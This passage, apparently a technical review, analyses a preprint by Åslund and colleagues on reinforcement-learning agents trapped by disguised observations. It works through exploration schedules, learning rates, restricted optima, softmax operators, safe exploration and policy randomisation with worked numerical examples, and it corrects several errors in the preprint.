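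This does not contradict the theorem of Singh and colleagues, because their schedule uses a separate visit count for each state. In an ordinary MDP, the agent would rarely reach the second state, so its count there would stay low and it would still explore often when it got there. The false observation merges the two counts, so the guarantee no longer holds. With ε = 1/√n, the agent is certain to leave a trap that takes two exploratory steps in a row to escape, but might never leave one that takes three. With ε = 1/log t, it eventually leaves a trap of any fixed depth.

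### Escape by relearning

So far the agent's estimates have been held fixed, but each loss of 30 lowers its estimate for a in y. With γ = 0.9, the estimates before the attack are 76.3 for a and 75.4 for b, a difference of exactly 0.9. In the trap, a earns −30 and leads to another observation of y, so the update moves the estimate for a towards −30 + 0.9 × 76.3 = 38.7. This target is 37.6 below the current estimate, so a step with learning rate α lowers the estimate by 37.6α. The agent comes to prefer b once the learning rates it has used in the trap add up to about 0.024.

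One step is enough at the constant rate of 0.1 used in the earlier calculation, or at any constant rate above 0.024. At a constant rate of 0.001, it takes 24 steps. If the rate is instead 1/N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken a on observing y, it takes about N/41 steps. An agent that has alternated between y and z for a million steps has N = 500,000, so it needs about 12,000 steps in the trap before its preferred action changes.

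Relearning is slow, but with ε = 1/n it is far quicker than waiting for a random action, which takes a median of 1.5 million steps for the same agent. The chance that exploration frees the agent before relearning does is only about 1.2%, however late the attack comes. Under this schedule, the fastest-fading in the table, the agent therefore almost always escapes by relearning, although the preprint treats the random action as the way out. With ε = 1/√n, the random action becomes the quicker route once N passes about 7,000, because the wait for it (2√N steps) is then shorter than the time needed to relearn (N/41 steps).

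Relearning can also keep the agent out of z, which a random action cannot. Once the agent prefers b on observing y, it also takes b in the real y, so it goes to x instead of z and earns 7.55 per step. This preference may not last at first, because the estimate for b drifts down towards 71.6, the value of alternating between y and x. When this estimate falls below the estimate for a, the agent returns to z and has to learn more. It spends up to about N/7 steps in z in total before it stays out permanently.

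### How fast the learning rate has to fall

The convergence theorem allows learning rates that fall more slowly than 1/N. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, compared 1/N with rates of the form 1/N^ω, where ω is between 1/2 and 1. The time Q-learning needs to converge grows polynomially with 1/(1 − γ) at the slower-falling rates but exponentially at 1/N, and they used a simple example to prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable. This is a good reason to avoid 1/N even if no one attacks the agent.

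A slower-falling learning rate also shortens the stay in the trap. With ω = 0.6, the agent with N = 500,000 changes its preferred action after about 63 steps instead of 12,000. But the delay still grows without limit as the attack comes later. The estimates settle because the squares of the learning rates have a finite sum. If the rates also fall steadily, this condition eventually forces them below 1/√n, and the delay then exceeds 0.024√N.

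A constant learning rate avoids the delay, but the estimates usually no longer converge exactly. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (Zhang and Xie, 2024) studies this case for an agent with a fixed exploratory policy. The influence of the initial estimates disappears exponentially fast. After that, the estimates fluctuate around a mean that differs from Q⋆ by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. Averaging many successive estimates removes the fluctuation but not this bias. Zhang and Xie reduce the bias by combining averages from runs with different learning rates, which cancels the largest part of the error.

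These corrections would help the trapped agent only if it kept acting on its latest estimates. An average over the last k estimates moves by only about 1/k of a change in the newest one, so an agent that acted on a long average would adapt as slowly as one with a small learning rate. It could use the average to report accurate values and the latest estimates to choose its actions, but noise in those estimates would still affect its actions.

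The three-state process, however, has no noise to average out, because every action has a fixed reward and a fixed next state. A Q-learner with a constant learning rate of 0.1 therefore converges exactly to Q⋆ as long as it keeps trying every action. It can also let its exploration fade and become optimal in the limit. If z then starts to look like y, it takes b after a single loss. The example therefore doesn't require the learning rate to fade. The conflict does arise in noisy environments, where a constant rate prevents the estimates from settling.

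Both fixed and decaying learning rates are used in practice. In the experiments for *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Rainbow's optimiser had a fixed learning rate. A2C's fell linearly to zero over the first 900,000 of the million training steps, so A2C could not learn during the last 100,000.

Permanent exploration, the remedy that Åslund and colleagues propose, addresses only half of this problem, because their convergence theorem keeps the classical conditions on the learning rate. In 2000, when Singh and colleagues proved convergence for learners that never stop exploring, they called this combination somewhat self-contradictory, because in the limit the agent still explores but can learn nothing new from what it finds. In the three-state example, an agent with ψ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 1/N leaves z about once every hundred steps and goes back almost every time, until it has accumulated enough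 losses to change its estimates.

### What the preprint proves

Åslund and colleagues use only the three-state example to show the conflict between optimality and escape, and later remark that there will always be some trade-off between optimality and resilience. They do not prove that every learner faces this trade-off, and they do not calculate a probability of escape or a waiting time.

They prove that their learners converge as long as no infection occurs, and their result on avoiding dangerous actions has the same condition. Åslund's thesis also keeps this condition and adds that an infected agent may still end up in an unsafe state. The case for permanent exploration after an attack therefore rests on the example.

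In the example, the probability that the learner leaves z within any fixed number of steps H provably goes to zero as the attack comes later. This holds for any Q-learner that satisfies the classical conditions, including GLIE exploration and learning rates whose squares have a finite sum. By the time of a sufficiently late attack, its estimates are close to Q⋆, so it prefers a to b in y by nearly 0.9. Its learning rate is by then too small for H losses of 30 to reverse this preference, and its ψ is so small that it is very unlikely to take b at random in H steps.

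The proof covers only agents that act on their current observation alone and whose exploration and learning rates both fade. An agent with memory can recognise the trap without exploring, and one with a constant learning rate can learn to leave it. A general impossibility theorem would also have to cover these agents. Lower bounds that cover such agents exist for a related problem, in which the rewards change without warning, but the preprint does not use them.

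## Learning a policy that never stops exploring

Åslund and colleagues respond to the trap by reducing exploration without ever stopping it. For ε-greedy exploration, they split ε into a part for learning, which falls to zero as under GLIE, and a part for robustness, which stays fixed at ε∞. The agent then always has some chance of taking the exit, but its behaviour never becomes optimal in the usual sense, so the method needs a different target and convergence theorem.

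Learning alone gives little reason to keep the permanent part of exploration, ε∞, so the reason to keep it has to be robustness. In policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, simply adding random actions makes the number of samples needed for an error of δ grow like 1/δ⁴. *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* (Ju and Lan, 2025) reports that a carefully timed schedule reduces this to 1/δ², and that other work reaches the same rate without any deliberate random actions.

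### Exploration that settles at ψ∞

The replacement for GLIE is called ψ∞-NGLIE, "ψ∞-non-greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". It has four requirements:

1. The agent visits every state infinitely often and takes every action there infinitely often.
2. In the limit, the exploration rule admits a single optimal solution.
3. The exploration parameter ψ converges to ψ∞.
4. At all times, ψ lies between its initial value ψ₀ and ψ∞.

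With ψ∞ = 0, this is meant to coincide with GLIE. The preprint gives the interval in the last requirement as [ψ₀, ψ∞], which is empty if exploration declines, so the endpoints must be swapped. It also states that the first requirement always holds when ψ∞ > 0. That is true of ε-greedy exploration in a communicating process, but not always otherwise, since an agent with three actions could eventually choose only between the best two and so try the third only finitely often.

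Some exploration rules depend on how large the Q-values are, so they have no single probability of a non-greedy action. To cover them, Åslund and colleagues define ψ through an averaging operator, ⊗, which turns the Q-values of a state into the value that an exploring agent expects there. For ε-greedy exploration with two actions, ⊗Q is (1 − ψ) times the larger value plus ψ times the smaller. To find ψ for any other rule, they apply its operator to an artificial set of Q-values, with 1 for one action and 0 for the rest, and subtract the result from 1. For ε-greedy exploration, this again gives ε − ε/|A|. For a rule that depends on the size of the Q-values, ψ is the probability of a non-greedy action only if the agent's Q-values are 1 for one action and 0 for the rest.

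### What the estimates converge to

Theorem 4.1 of the preprint states that the estimates converge to the solution of a Bellman equation in which the operator ⊗, at its final setting, replaces the maximum:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ⊗ Q(s′, ·), summed over all next states s′.

The equation as printed leaves out γ, although the proof includes it. The theorem covers Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa for interrupted agents, and a version of Q-learning that uses ⊗ instead of the maximum. It requires ψ∞-NGLIE exploration and the classical conditions on the process, the rewards and the learning rates. It also requires ⊗ to be a non-expansion at every moment, which means that if no Q-value changes by more than d, the output of ⊗ changes by at most d.

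The proof rests on a lemma about stochastic approximation that Jaakkola and colleagues introduced and Singh and colleagues extended. Let Δ be the error of one entry in the table, meaning its distance from the solution. A correction turns Δ into (1 − α)Δ + αF, where F is the error of the new sample. Under the usual conditions on the learning rates and on the variance of F, all errors go to zero with probability one if

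|expected F| ≤ γ × (largest current error) + c,

where c may be positive but has to vanish over time. The extension consists of this extra term, which allows for an exploration rule that is still changing.

For Sarsa, the expected F is γ times the difference between two averages: the current estimates averaged under the current exploration rule, and the solution averaged under the final rule. The proof inserts a third average between them, the solution under the current rule. The difference then splits into two steps:

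- The first step changes the table but keeps the rule. Because ⊗ is a non-expansion, it contributes at most γ times the largest current error.
- The second step changes the rule but keeps the table, and its contribution is c. With two actions, c is at most γ|ψ − ψ∞| times the largest difference between the two Q-values in any state.

In the three-state process with γ = 0.9 and ψ∞ = 0.01, that largest difference is 38.6. Therefore c is at most 0.35 when ψ is 0.02, and it goes to zero as ψ falls to 0.01.

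The preprint defines a non-expansion incorrectly, and Åslund's thesis repeats the error. The definition requires the output to change by at most γ times the largest change in the inputs, for some γ below one. This defines a contraction, and none of the exploration rules satisfies it, because if every Q-value rises by 1, the maximum and any average also rise by 1. Singh and colleagues give the correct definition, with a constant of one. The error doesn't affect the proof, because the discount factor in the Bellman equation supplies the factor below one.

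### The restricted optimum

Singh and colleagues describe a large class of exploration rules called restricted rank-based randomised (RRR) policies. The agent ranks the actions by Q-value and takes the action of rank i with a fixed probability T(i), which never increases with i. With ε-greedy exploration, T(1) is 1 − ε + ε/|A|, and T(i) is ε/|A| for every other rank. The agent controls only the ranking. For these policies, the solution is the restricted optimum, which is the ranking with the highest return given the fixed probabilities.

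When a set of numbers changes, its ith largest value moves no further than the number that moved most, and neither does a fixed average of the ranked values. Rank-based rules are therefore non-expansions. To show that the solution is the restricted optimum, Singh and colleagues construct a second decision process in which each action is a complete ranking of the original actions, and the rewards and transitions are the averages which that ranking produces. An ordinary optimal policy in the second process is a restricted optimum in the first. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, use the same idea for an agent that follows a fixed exploratory policy with some probability and chooses freely otherwise. Existing algorithms that they adapted to seek the restricted optimum outperformed the originals on Atari games and simulated robots.

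The second process makes the three-state example easy to solve. An agent that prefers b in z earns an average of 16(1 − ψ) − 30ψ per step there, and one that prefers a in x earns 15(1 − ψ) − ψ. From both states it returns to y with probability 1 − ψ and otherwise stays where it is, so it should head for the state with the higher average. The two averages are equal when 1 − ψ = 29ψ, which gives ψ = 1/30. The agent should take a in y and go to z when ψ is below this threshold, and take b and go to x when ψ is above it, because the accidental losses of 30 in z then outweigh the higher reward there. The threshold does not depend on the discount factor, and in terms of ε it is 1/15. Åslund and colleagues note that such a threshold exists but do not calculate it.

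The table shows the restricted optimum's average reward before and after z starts to look like y, with the agent's estimates held fixed.

| ψ | Greedy action in y | Reward per step before | Reward per step after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 8.05 | −30 |
| 0.01 | a | 7.86 | −29.2 |
| 0.03 | a | 7.47 | −27.7 |
| 0.04 | b | 7.37 | 7.37 |
| 0.1 | b | 6.99 | 6.99 |

Below the threshold, escaping through random actions still barely helps. Tripling ψ from 0.01 to 0.03 lowers reward by 0.39 per step before the attack and recovers only 1.5 per step after it. At the threshold, the agent receives 7.41, about 0.65 less than the optimum. Just above it, the attack doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the greedy action for the observation y is now b, which also exits z. Exploration still protects the agent here, but mainly by changing which action it learns to prefer rather than through the random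 actions themselves.

This protection depends on the learner accounting for its own exploration, which plain Q-learning, an off-policy method, does not do. At ψ = 0.1 it still prefers action a in state y, so it earns 6.15 per step before the attack instead of 6.99, and −22.5 after it. Singh and colleagues point out that plain Q-learning misses the restricted optimum in general. The "Q-learning" in Theorem 4.1 reaches it only because ⊗ replaces the maximum.

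The protection also depends on which state x resembles. If x looks like y instead, an agent with ψ = 0.04 prefers b in x and stays there for 25 steps on average. It earns about −0.3 per step, and in this case the random action gets it out.

Once the agent has learned the restricted optimum, it can reduce its exploration without losing reward. Shani and colleagues prove this for any process in which the agent mixes its own choice with a fixed exploratory policy. They also show that reducing exploration can lower reward when Gaussian noise is added to continuous actions. In the three-state process, an agent that learned with ψ = 0.04 and then stopped exploring would earn 7.55 per step, but the disguise of x as y would trap it permanently.

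For processes that are too large to solve by hand, Shani and colleagues bound the loss from permanent exploration. If L is the largest expected loss from acting once according to the exploratory policy and optimally afterwards, then permanent exploration at rate ε lowers the discounted value of any state by at most εL/(1 − γ). In the three-state process with γ = 0.9, L is 19.2, the expected loss from one uniformly random action in z. For ε = 0.02 the bound is 3.8, while the true loss is at most 2.1. A bound based only on the range of the rewards would be 92. Permanent exploration therefore lowers the value only slightly where the agent can easily make up for a single random action, but much more where one such action can cause a large loss.

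### When the exploration rate does not settle

The third requirement of ψ∞-NGLIE is that ψ converges, which excludes schedules that keep crossing a threshold like 1/30. To show why this matters, Åslund and colleagues consider an agent whose exploration rate is below the threshold at even steps and above it at odd steps. The restricted optimum in y then alternates between a and b, and they conclude that the table of estimates oscillates too.

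This argument is right that no single restricted policy is optimal for both exploration rates. But the preprint assumes learning rates that go to zero, so each correction moves the table's estimates less than the one before. The table therefore cannot track a change at every step, and it averages over the two exploration rates instead.

A slower alternation does produce the oscillation. Suppose the agent keeps ψ at 0.01 until its estimates are close to the solution for that rate, in which a beats b in y by 0.64. It then keeps ψ at 0.1 until they are close to the solution for that rate, in which b beats a by 1.98, and continues switching between the two rates indefinitely. Each period has to be longer than the last because the learning rate keeps falling, but the remaining learning rates always have an infinite sum, so the agent can always get close to the next solution. Its preference in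 y therefore changes infinitely often, which proves the preprint's claim that some rank-based schedules never converge.

### Why Boltzmann exploration can have two answers

Under Boltzmann exploration, the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). At β = 0 it chooses uniformly, and as β grows it approaches the greedy policy. The agent explores often when action values are close and almost never when they are far apart, which seems better than choosing blindly among all actions. However, for any β strictly between zero and infinity, the Boltzmann operator is not a non-expansion.

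With β = 2 and two actions worth 1 and 0, the Boltzmann average is 0.881. If the values change to 1.1 and −0.1, the average becomes 1.000. Each value has moved by 0.1, but the average has moved by 0.119. It rises both because the better action is worth more and because the wider gap makes the agent choose that action more often. If γ is close to one, discounting does not shrink the change to 0.1 or less.

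As a result, an agent's estimates can be self-reinforcing. The higher an agent's estimate of an action's value, the more often it takes that action, and the better the states leading to it look. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gave the first published example in which two different sets of estimates solve the equation. The example is a process with two states, one of them terminal, two actions and γ = 0.98. When Asadi and Littman ran Sarsa on it with β = 16.55 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, the estimates never stabilised, because noise kept moving them from one solution to the other.

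From this example, Åslund and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann exploration can be ψ∞-NGLIE only if it becomes fully greedy or fully uniform. The example uses a single β, but rescaling extends it to the other values. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves all the action probabilities unchanged, so for every finite β above zero there is a process with two solutions. The conclusion concerns guarantees that hold for every process, and Boltzmann exploration may well have a unique solution in a particular one.

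In practice, the failure seems to be uncommon. Asadi and Littman generated 200 random processes and solved each by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation with the Boltzmann operator. The calculation did not finish within 1,000 iterations in 8 of them, and 3 had more than one solution. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) found that using this operator instead of the maximum in the learning targets of deep Q-networks improved their test scores, whichever exploration strategy they used. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) gives the possibility of several solutions as a reason to change the operator over time.

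Åslund and colleagues suggest another repair, in which the agent chooses uniformly among all actions with a fixed probability ε∞ and otherwise follows a Boltzmann policy whose β grows without limit. In the limit, this rule is ε-greedy exploration. They say that the agent ends up choosing between its best and second-best actions, but this is a mistake, since the uniform choice can pick any action.

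### Mellowmax and later softmax operators

Asadi and Littman proposed a different operator, mellowmax, which is a non-expansion at every setting. For n actions it is

mm(Q) = (1/ω) log[(1/n) Σ exp(ωQ(s, a))], summed over all actions a.

Mellowmax approaches the maximum as ω grows and the plain average as ω goes to zero. On the same 200 random processes, it always converged, and each process had a single solution. Mellowmax gives a value but not a policy, so Asadi and Littman choose the most random policy whose expected Q-value equals mm(Q). This is a Boltzmann policy with a separate β for each state, set so that the average stays a non-expansion.

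*Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator* argues that ω needs tuning for every task and that it is unclear how far the mellowmax solution can be from the optimum. A simple bound answers the second objection for an exact table. Mellowmax is at most (log n)/ω below the maximum, so its solution is at most γ(log n)/(ω(1 − γ)) below Q⋆. The bound does not carry over to neural networks, which add their own errors.

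Later work also shows that a constant β is compatible with a unique solution if the learner's objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, as in entropy-regularised learning. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the resulting Bellman operator is a contraction when rewards are bounded and γ is below one, and that the optimal policy has the Boltzmann form. If the reference policy is uniform, the operator is exactly mellowmax, with ω equal to β. The preprint's objection to Boltzmann exploration therefore applies only to a learner that maximises reward without this penalty.

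Two other papers describe cases where this guarantee can fail. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) considers processes in which the discount factor depends on the transition and some actions amplify future value. An optimal agent may avoid those actions, but a Boltzmann agent always has some chance of taking them, and if β is too low, its values have no finite solution. This cannot happen with a constant discount factor below one. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) studies learners that approximate the table. For these learners, the contraction holds everywhere only when the policy is random enough, so the paper's method starts with a very random policy and makes it greedier in stages.

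### The same ψ under different rules

A value of ψ = 0.01 means something different under each rule. The next table compares three rules in the three-state process with γ = 0.9, for an agent whose estimates are fixed at Q⋆. With only two actions, every rank-based rule is a form of ε-greedy exploration.

| Rule with ψ = 0.01 | Cost per step before the attack | Takes a in the real z | Mean steps to leave z disguised as y | Mean steps to leave z disguised as x |
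|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy or rank-based | 0.19 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mellowmax, ω = 69.3 | 0.01 | 1 in 3,800 | 90 | 940 |
| Boltzmann, β = 4.6 | 0.01 | 1 in 10⁷⁷ | 64 | 5 × 10¹⁸ |

The differences come from the gap between the two Q-values in each state, which is 0.9 in y, 9.4 in x and 38.5 in z. A rank-based agent's action probabilities don't depend on the size of this gap. Under mellowmax, the probability of the inferior action is close to ψ divided by the gap, and under Boltzmann exploration it falls exponentially as the gap grows. Both of these probabilities therefore depend on the units of reward. If every reward were ten times as large, the mellowmax agent would need about 9,400 steps to leave z disguised as x, while the rank-based agent would still need 100.

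Before the attack, sensitivity to the gap helps, because the agent almost never takes the action that loses 30 in z. After the attack, the agent uses the Q-values of the state it appears to be in. If z looks like y, the two actions seem almost equally good, and the agent soon tries the exit. If z looks like x, the exit seems clearly worse than staying, and a Boltzmann agent practically never takes it.

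## Which random actions to allow

A fixed ψ determines how often an agent departs from its greedy action, but not which other action it takes. In the three-state process, each state has only one other action, so there is no choice to make. With five actions, the designer has to divide ψ among the other four. Dividing it evenly makes the agent harder to trap, but if one of those actions is a step off a cliff, the agent should never take it at random.

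### The adversary's plan B

Åslund and colleagues object to their own rule that an agent could keep exploring forever and still end up choosing between only two actions. Suppose that in the limit it takes its greedy action with probability 1 − ψ∞ and its second-best action the rest of the time. If the greedy action serves the adversary's plan A, the adversary needs only a plan B for the second-best action. An agent that sometimes takes its third-best action as well forces the adversary to find a plan C.

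They therefore measure resilience by how evenly the agent divides ψ. If the m non-greedy actions have probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the mean is ψ/m and the variance is

σ² = (1/m) Σ (pᵢ − ψ/m)², summed over the non-greedy actions.

The preprint defines the policy with the larger variance as more resilient. This is backwards, because the variance is largest when the second-best action gets all of ψ, which is the case the preprint objects to. Elsewhere, the preprint calls ε-greedy exploration resilient, although its variance is zero, and proves another rule resilient by letting its variance go to zero. Åslund's thesis reverses the definition, so that the policy with the smaller variance is more resilient.

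With five actions and ψ = 0.1, ε-greedy exploration gives each of the four non-greedy actions a probability of 0.025, so their variance is 0. If the second-best action gets all of ψ, the variance is (0.075² + 3 × 0.025²)/4, or about 0.0019.

Even in the corrected version, variance is an imperfect measure of how easily an agent escapes traps. An adversary who can choose the trap will make its exit the action that the agent takes least often, so the smallest of the four probabilities matters most. Suppose one agent uses the probabilities 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and another uses 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0. The second agent counts as more resilient because its variance is lower (0.00063, compared with 0.00068). Yet an adversary can trap the second agent forever, but the first for only 100 steps on average.

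### Actions too dangerous to take at random

An agent that divides a ψ of 0.1 evenly among four actions and walks 20 steps along the edge of a cliff has a 40% chance of falling off. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a similar hazard, an island where a robot must reach a goal without touching the water. The agents received their distance from the water as extra information, but neither Rainbow nor A2C had a way to use it as a constraint. Both learned the route, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

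Åslund and colleagues call an action unsafe if it can take the agent to a state that damages or destroys it or leaves it stuck, with a reward below some negative threshold, or if such a state will follow whatever the agent does next. The thesis uses only the threshold, r†, and counts an action as unsafe if it earns r† or less. A critical state is one where the agent could take an unsafe action. (The inequality printed for critical states has the wrong sign and would make a state critical when a harmless step follows.) In the three-state process with r† = −10, the only unsafe action is action a in state z, so z is the only critical state.

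A rank-based rule can avoid unsafe actions by letting the probability of the lowest ranks go to zero. On a grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, a rectangular cliff makes at most one action unsafe in any state, so banning the fifth rank is enough. A cliff with an inner corner would require banning the fourth as well. The thesis proves that an agent with the right number of banned ranks avoids unsafe actions in the limit, apart from a small probability that covers accidents, but the designer has to know that number in advance.

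The learned Q-values may not reveal that an action is unsafe. The thesis converts r† into a threshold for Q-values, r†/(1 − γ), which is the value of receiving r† at every step forever. An unsafe action has a Q-value far above this threshold if the agent recovers afterwards. In the three-state process with γ = 0.9 and r† = −30, the threshold is −300, but action a in state z has a Q-value of 46.2 because the agent earns good rewards after the loss. Counting the actions below the threshold would therefore suggest that no action needs to be banned.

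The ban should also be limited to critical states, according to a remark in the thesis. When there are two actions, banning the lower-ranked one in every state leaves only the greedy action and brings back the original trap.

Another approach leaves the exploration rule unchanged and checks each action before the agent carries it out. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests such "shields" on grids from the same suite. The simplest shield replaces any unsafe action with a fixed fallback. The agents explore at a rate of ε = 0.5, which would be far too high near a cliff without a shield. Here too, someone has to specify what is unsafe.

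### A rule that adjusts to the danger

To avoid counting unsafe actions, Åslund and colleagues combine rank-based exploration with mellowmax. The greedy action keeps a fixed probability T(1), and mellowmax applies to the rest. If Q₍ᵢ₎ is the ith largest Q-value in a state, the value of that state to the exploring agent is

T(1) Q₍₁₎ + (1 − T(1)) · (1/ω) log[ (1/(|A| − 1)) Σ exp(ωQ₍ᵢ₎) ], summed over ranks i = 2 to |A|.

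This operator is a non-expansion, so the convergence theorem applies. To act, the agent takes its greedy action with probability T(1). Otherwise it picks among the remaining actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where β makes their average Q-value equal to the mellowmax term. Under plain mellowmax, the agent can only spread its exploration more evenly by moving closer to a fully random policy. Here ψ stays at 1 − T(1) while ω controls the spread. A small ω divides ψ almost evenly, and a very large one gives nearly all of it to the second-best action. (The preprint gets this the wrong way round in its proof, where ω goes to infinity and the variance supposedly to zero.)

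The agent rarely takes an action with a very low Q-value, but it never rules one out, because bounded rewards keep every Q-value finite. Åslund and colleagues call the remaining risk negligible. The next table shows how large that risk is at the edge of a cliff, with five actions and ψ = 0.1. Three of the non-greedy actions have equal Q-values, and the fourth, stepping off the cliff, has a Q-value 100 lower. The last column is for an agent that is instead in a trap that looks like the cliff edge and can leave only by moving toward the apparent drop.

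| Rule | Chance of stepping off, per step | Variance (× 10⁻⁴) | Chance of a fall in 20 steps | Mean steps to leave the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.025 | 0 | 40% | 40 |
| RRR-mellowmax, ω = 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.2 | 29% | 58 |
| RRR-mellowmax, ω = 1 | 0.00029 | 2.0 | 0.6% | about 3,500 |
| Lowest rank banned | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | never leaves |
| Second-best action only | 0 | 19 | 0 | never leaves |

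With ω = 1 the risk of stepping off the cliff is small, but it decreases slowly as the penalty G for falling grows. When G is large, the probability of stepping off is close to 0.29ψ/(ωG), so a penalty ten times as large makes a fall ten times less likely and the expected loss from falling stays the same. The proof in the thesis treats β as fixed, which would make the probability shrink exponentially with G, but β depends on the Q-values and gets smaller as G grows. Since the risk at each visit is constant for a given penalty, an agent that keeps returning to the edge will eventually fall.

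### When the only exit is forbidden

The last two columns of the table both depend on p, the probability that the agent moves south when it sees the cliff edge. Suppose there is a pit elsewhere whose only exit is to the south, and the adversary makes the pit look like the cliff edge. At each step, p is then the agent's chance of falling if it is at the edge and of escaping if it is in the pit, so an agent with p = 0 never leaves the pit. If the agent passes the edge 1,000 times and the designer accepts a 1% chance of a fall, p can be at most about 0.00001, which makes the mean wait in the pit at least about 100,000 steps.

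If the adversary can make a trap look like a state where the only action that escapes the trap is unsafe, no rule that chooses actions from the current observation alone can avoid this conflict, however it divides ψ. A shield has the same weakness if its safety check uses the false observation, because it will block the escape action too.

The attack that Åslund and colleagues describe is different because, when z looks like y, the exit is b, which is harmless in y. A designer can ban a in z and keep ψ at 0.01 in the other two states, and the agent will still leave the trap after 100 steps on average. The ban also raises the reward before the attack from 7.86 to 8.04 per step, because the agent no longer loses 30 by accident.

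However, the adversary can make x look like z instead. The exit from x is a, which the safety rule bans when the agent sees z. The agent normally alternates between y and z, but after about 200 steps it explores with b in y and ends up in x. From then on it takes b and loses 1 at every step. Without the ban, it would leave x after 100 steps on average and earn 4.9 per step over the long run. A fully greedy agent would do better still, earning 8.05 per step, because it never explores and so never enters x.

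This trap is permanent only if the ban is absolute and applies to the action itself. Åslund's thesis bans ranks, and only in the limit. Under its schedule for interruptible agents, the probability of a banned rank falls like 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen the observation. The agent therefore escapes eventually, but if the attack comes after a million observations, escape takes at least 1,000 steps on average, and it takes longer if the attack comes later. Exploration of the forbidden action thus fades over time, which is the kind of exploration the preprint set out to replace.

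A ban based on rank also ends if the ranking changes. In x disguised as z, each loss lowers the agent's estimate for b, and once that estimate falls below the one for a, the agent switches to a. With γ = 0.9, the switch takes about 52 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.1. If the learning rate is 1/N and the agent has already taken b in z 500,000 times, the switch takes about 90 million steps.

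The theorems do not rule out any of this. Åslund and colleagues call an agent "virtuously safe" if it combines permanent exploration, resilience and safe exploration with interruptibility and convergence, and give two designs that meet the definition. But resilience here describes only the spread of the action probabilities, and the safety results hold only until the infection. A virtuously safe agent can therefore still be unable to escape x.

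### Randomness against an opponent

Åslund and colleagues take their experimental evidence for random exploration from a room in *AI Safety Gridworlds* where a foe hides a reward in one of two boxes, so the agent has to be unpredictable. The room has two other versions. In one, a friend puts the reward in the box that the agent seems likely to open, and in the other the location is random. Friend and foe both predict the agent's choice from its past choices, with more weight on recent ones. The designers trained each agent separately in each version, with 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs.

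A2C was almost optimal in all three rooms. Rainbow did well with the friend and, for most seeds, in the neutral room. It lost to the foe because it relied on exploratory moves to choose a box, and these became too rare.

Rainbow spread its exploration evenly over all possible moves, so its variance was zero and it was as resilient as the thesis's definition allows. But only the choice between left and right mattered, and a policy that randomises just that choice does much better. The result is therefore stronger support for randomising the right choice than for a high exploration rate.

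Another environment in the suite shows the danger of too much exploration. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for a reward of 5, but this raises its ε to 0.9, so it takes much longer to reach a reward of 50. Rainbow, which estimates the value of acting without exploration, learned to drink the whisky, but a version with Sarsa updates learned to avoid it.

Later work used the room with the foe to test agents that model their opponent. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) put a penalty in the other box, and *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) set the two boxes at +50 and −50, so choosing at random earns 0 on average. In *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), a learner that tracks the opponent's behaviour and gradually forgets old evidence also earned 0, the best that a fixed policy can do. A learner that modelled the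 opponent as another learner and predicted where it would put the reward earned about 40. Randomising protects an agent that cannot predict its adversary, but it gives up most of the available reward when the adversary is this predictable. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the suite with language models and includes the room as a test of adversarial robustness.

### The price of being unpredictable

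In *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization*, Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues (2006) studied how much reward an agent has to give up to be unpredictable. Their main example is a drone that patrols several regions while an unknown adversary watches. They assume that the adversary knows the drone's position and policy, so only randomness in the policy can hide the drone's next move.

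They measure this randomness by entropy, −Σ p log p over the actions in a state, and weight each state by how often the agent visits it. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is a lower bound on the average number of yes-or-no questions the adversary needs to identify the next action. For a given ψ, entropy is highest when all non-greedy actions are equally likely, which supports the thesis's version of resilience over the preprint's. With five actions and ψ = 0.1, the entropy is 0.67 bits under ε-greedy exploration and 0.47 bits if the second-best action gets all of ψ.

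The designer sets a minimum expected reward and looks for the policy with the highest entropy that still achieves it. This problem is neither convex nor concave, so there is no known guarantee of solving it quickly. Paruchuri and colleagues therefore also solve an easier problem, in which every action must have a probability of at least β/|A|. They maximise the reward under that constraint and adjust β until the reward equals the minimum. The solution is the restricted optimum for ε-greedy exploration with ε = β, so their method amounts to choosing ε according to how much reward the designer is willing to lose. In the three-state process, a designer who accepts 7.37 per step instead of 8.05 gets ε = 0.08.

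They tested the methods on ten randomly generated patrol problems with 28 to 40 states. An agent required to earn the maximum reward was fully deterministic, while one required to earn only about half of it could reach the maximum entropy. The exact method's policies had only about 10% more entropy than those of the easier method, which ran seven times faster. In a simulated attack, the adversary had to ask more questions when the policy had higher entropy. In *Coordinating randomized policies for increasing security of agent systems*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues later chose between two approaches to patrolling depending on what the defender knows about the adversary.

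High entropy makes an agent's next move harder for an adversary to guess, but it does not guarantee escape from a trap. If an agent bans one of its four non-greedy actions and divides a ψ of 0.1 equally among the other three, its entropy is 0.63 bits, but it can't escape a trap whose only exit is the banned action. An agent that gives the four actions probabilities of 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has a lower entropy, 0.60 bits, but it can leave through any exit.

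### What maximum-entropy policies are robust to

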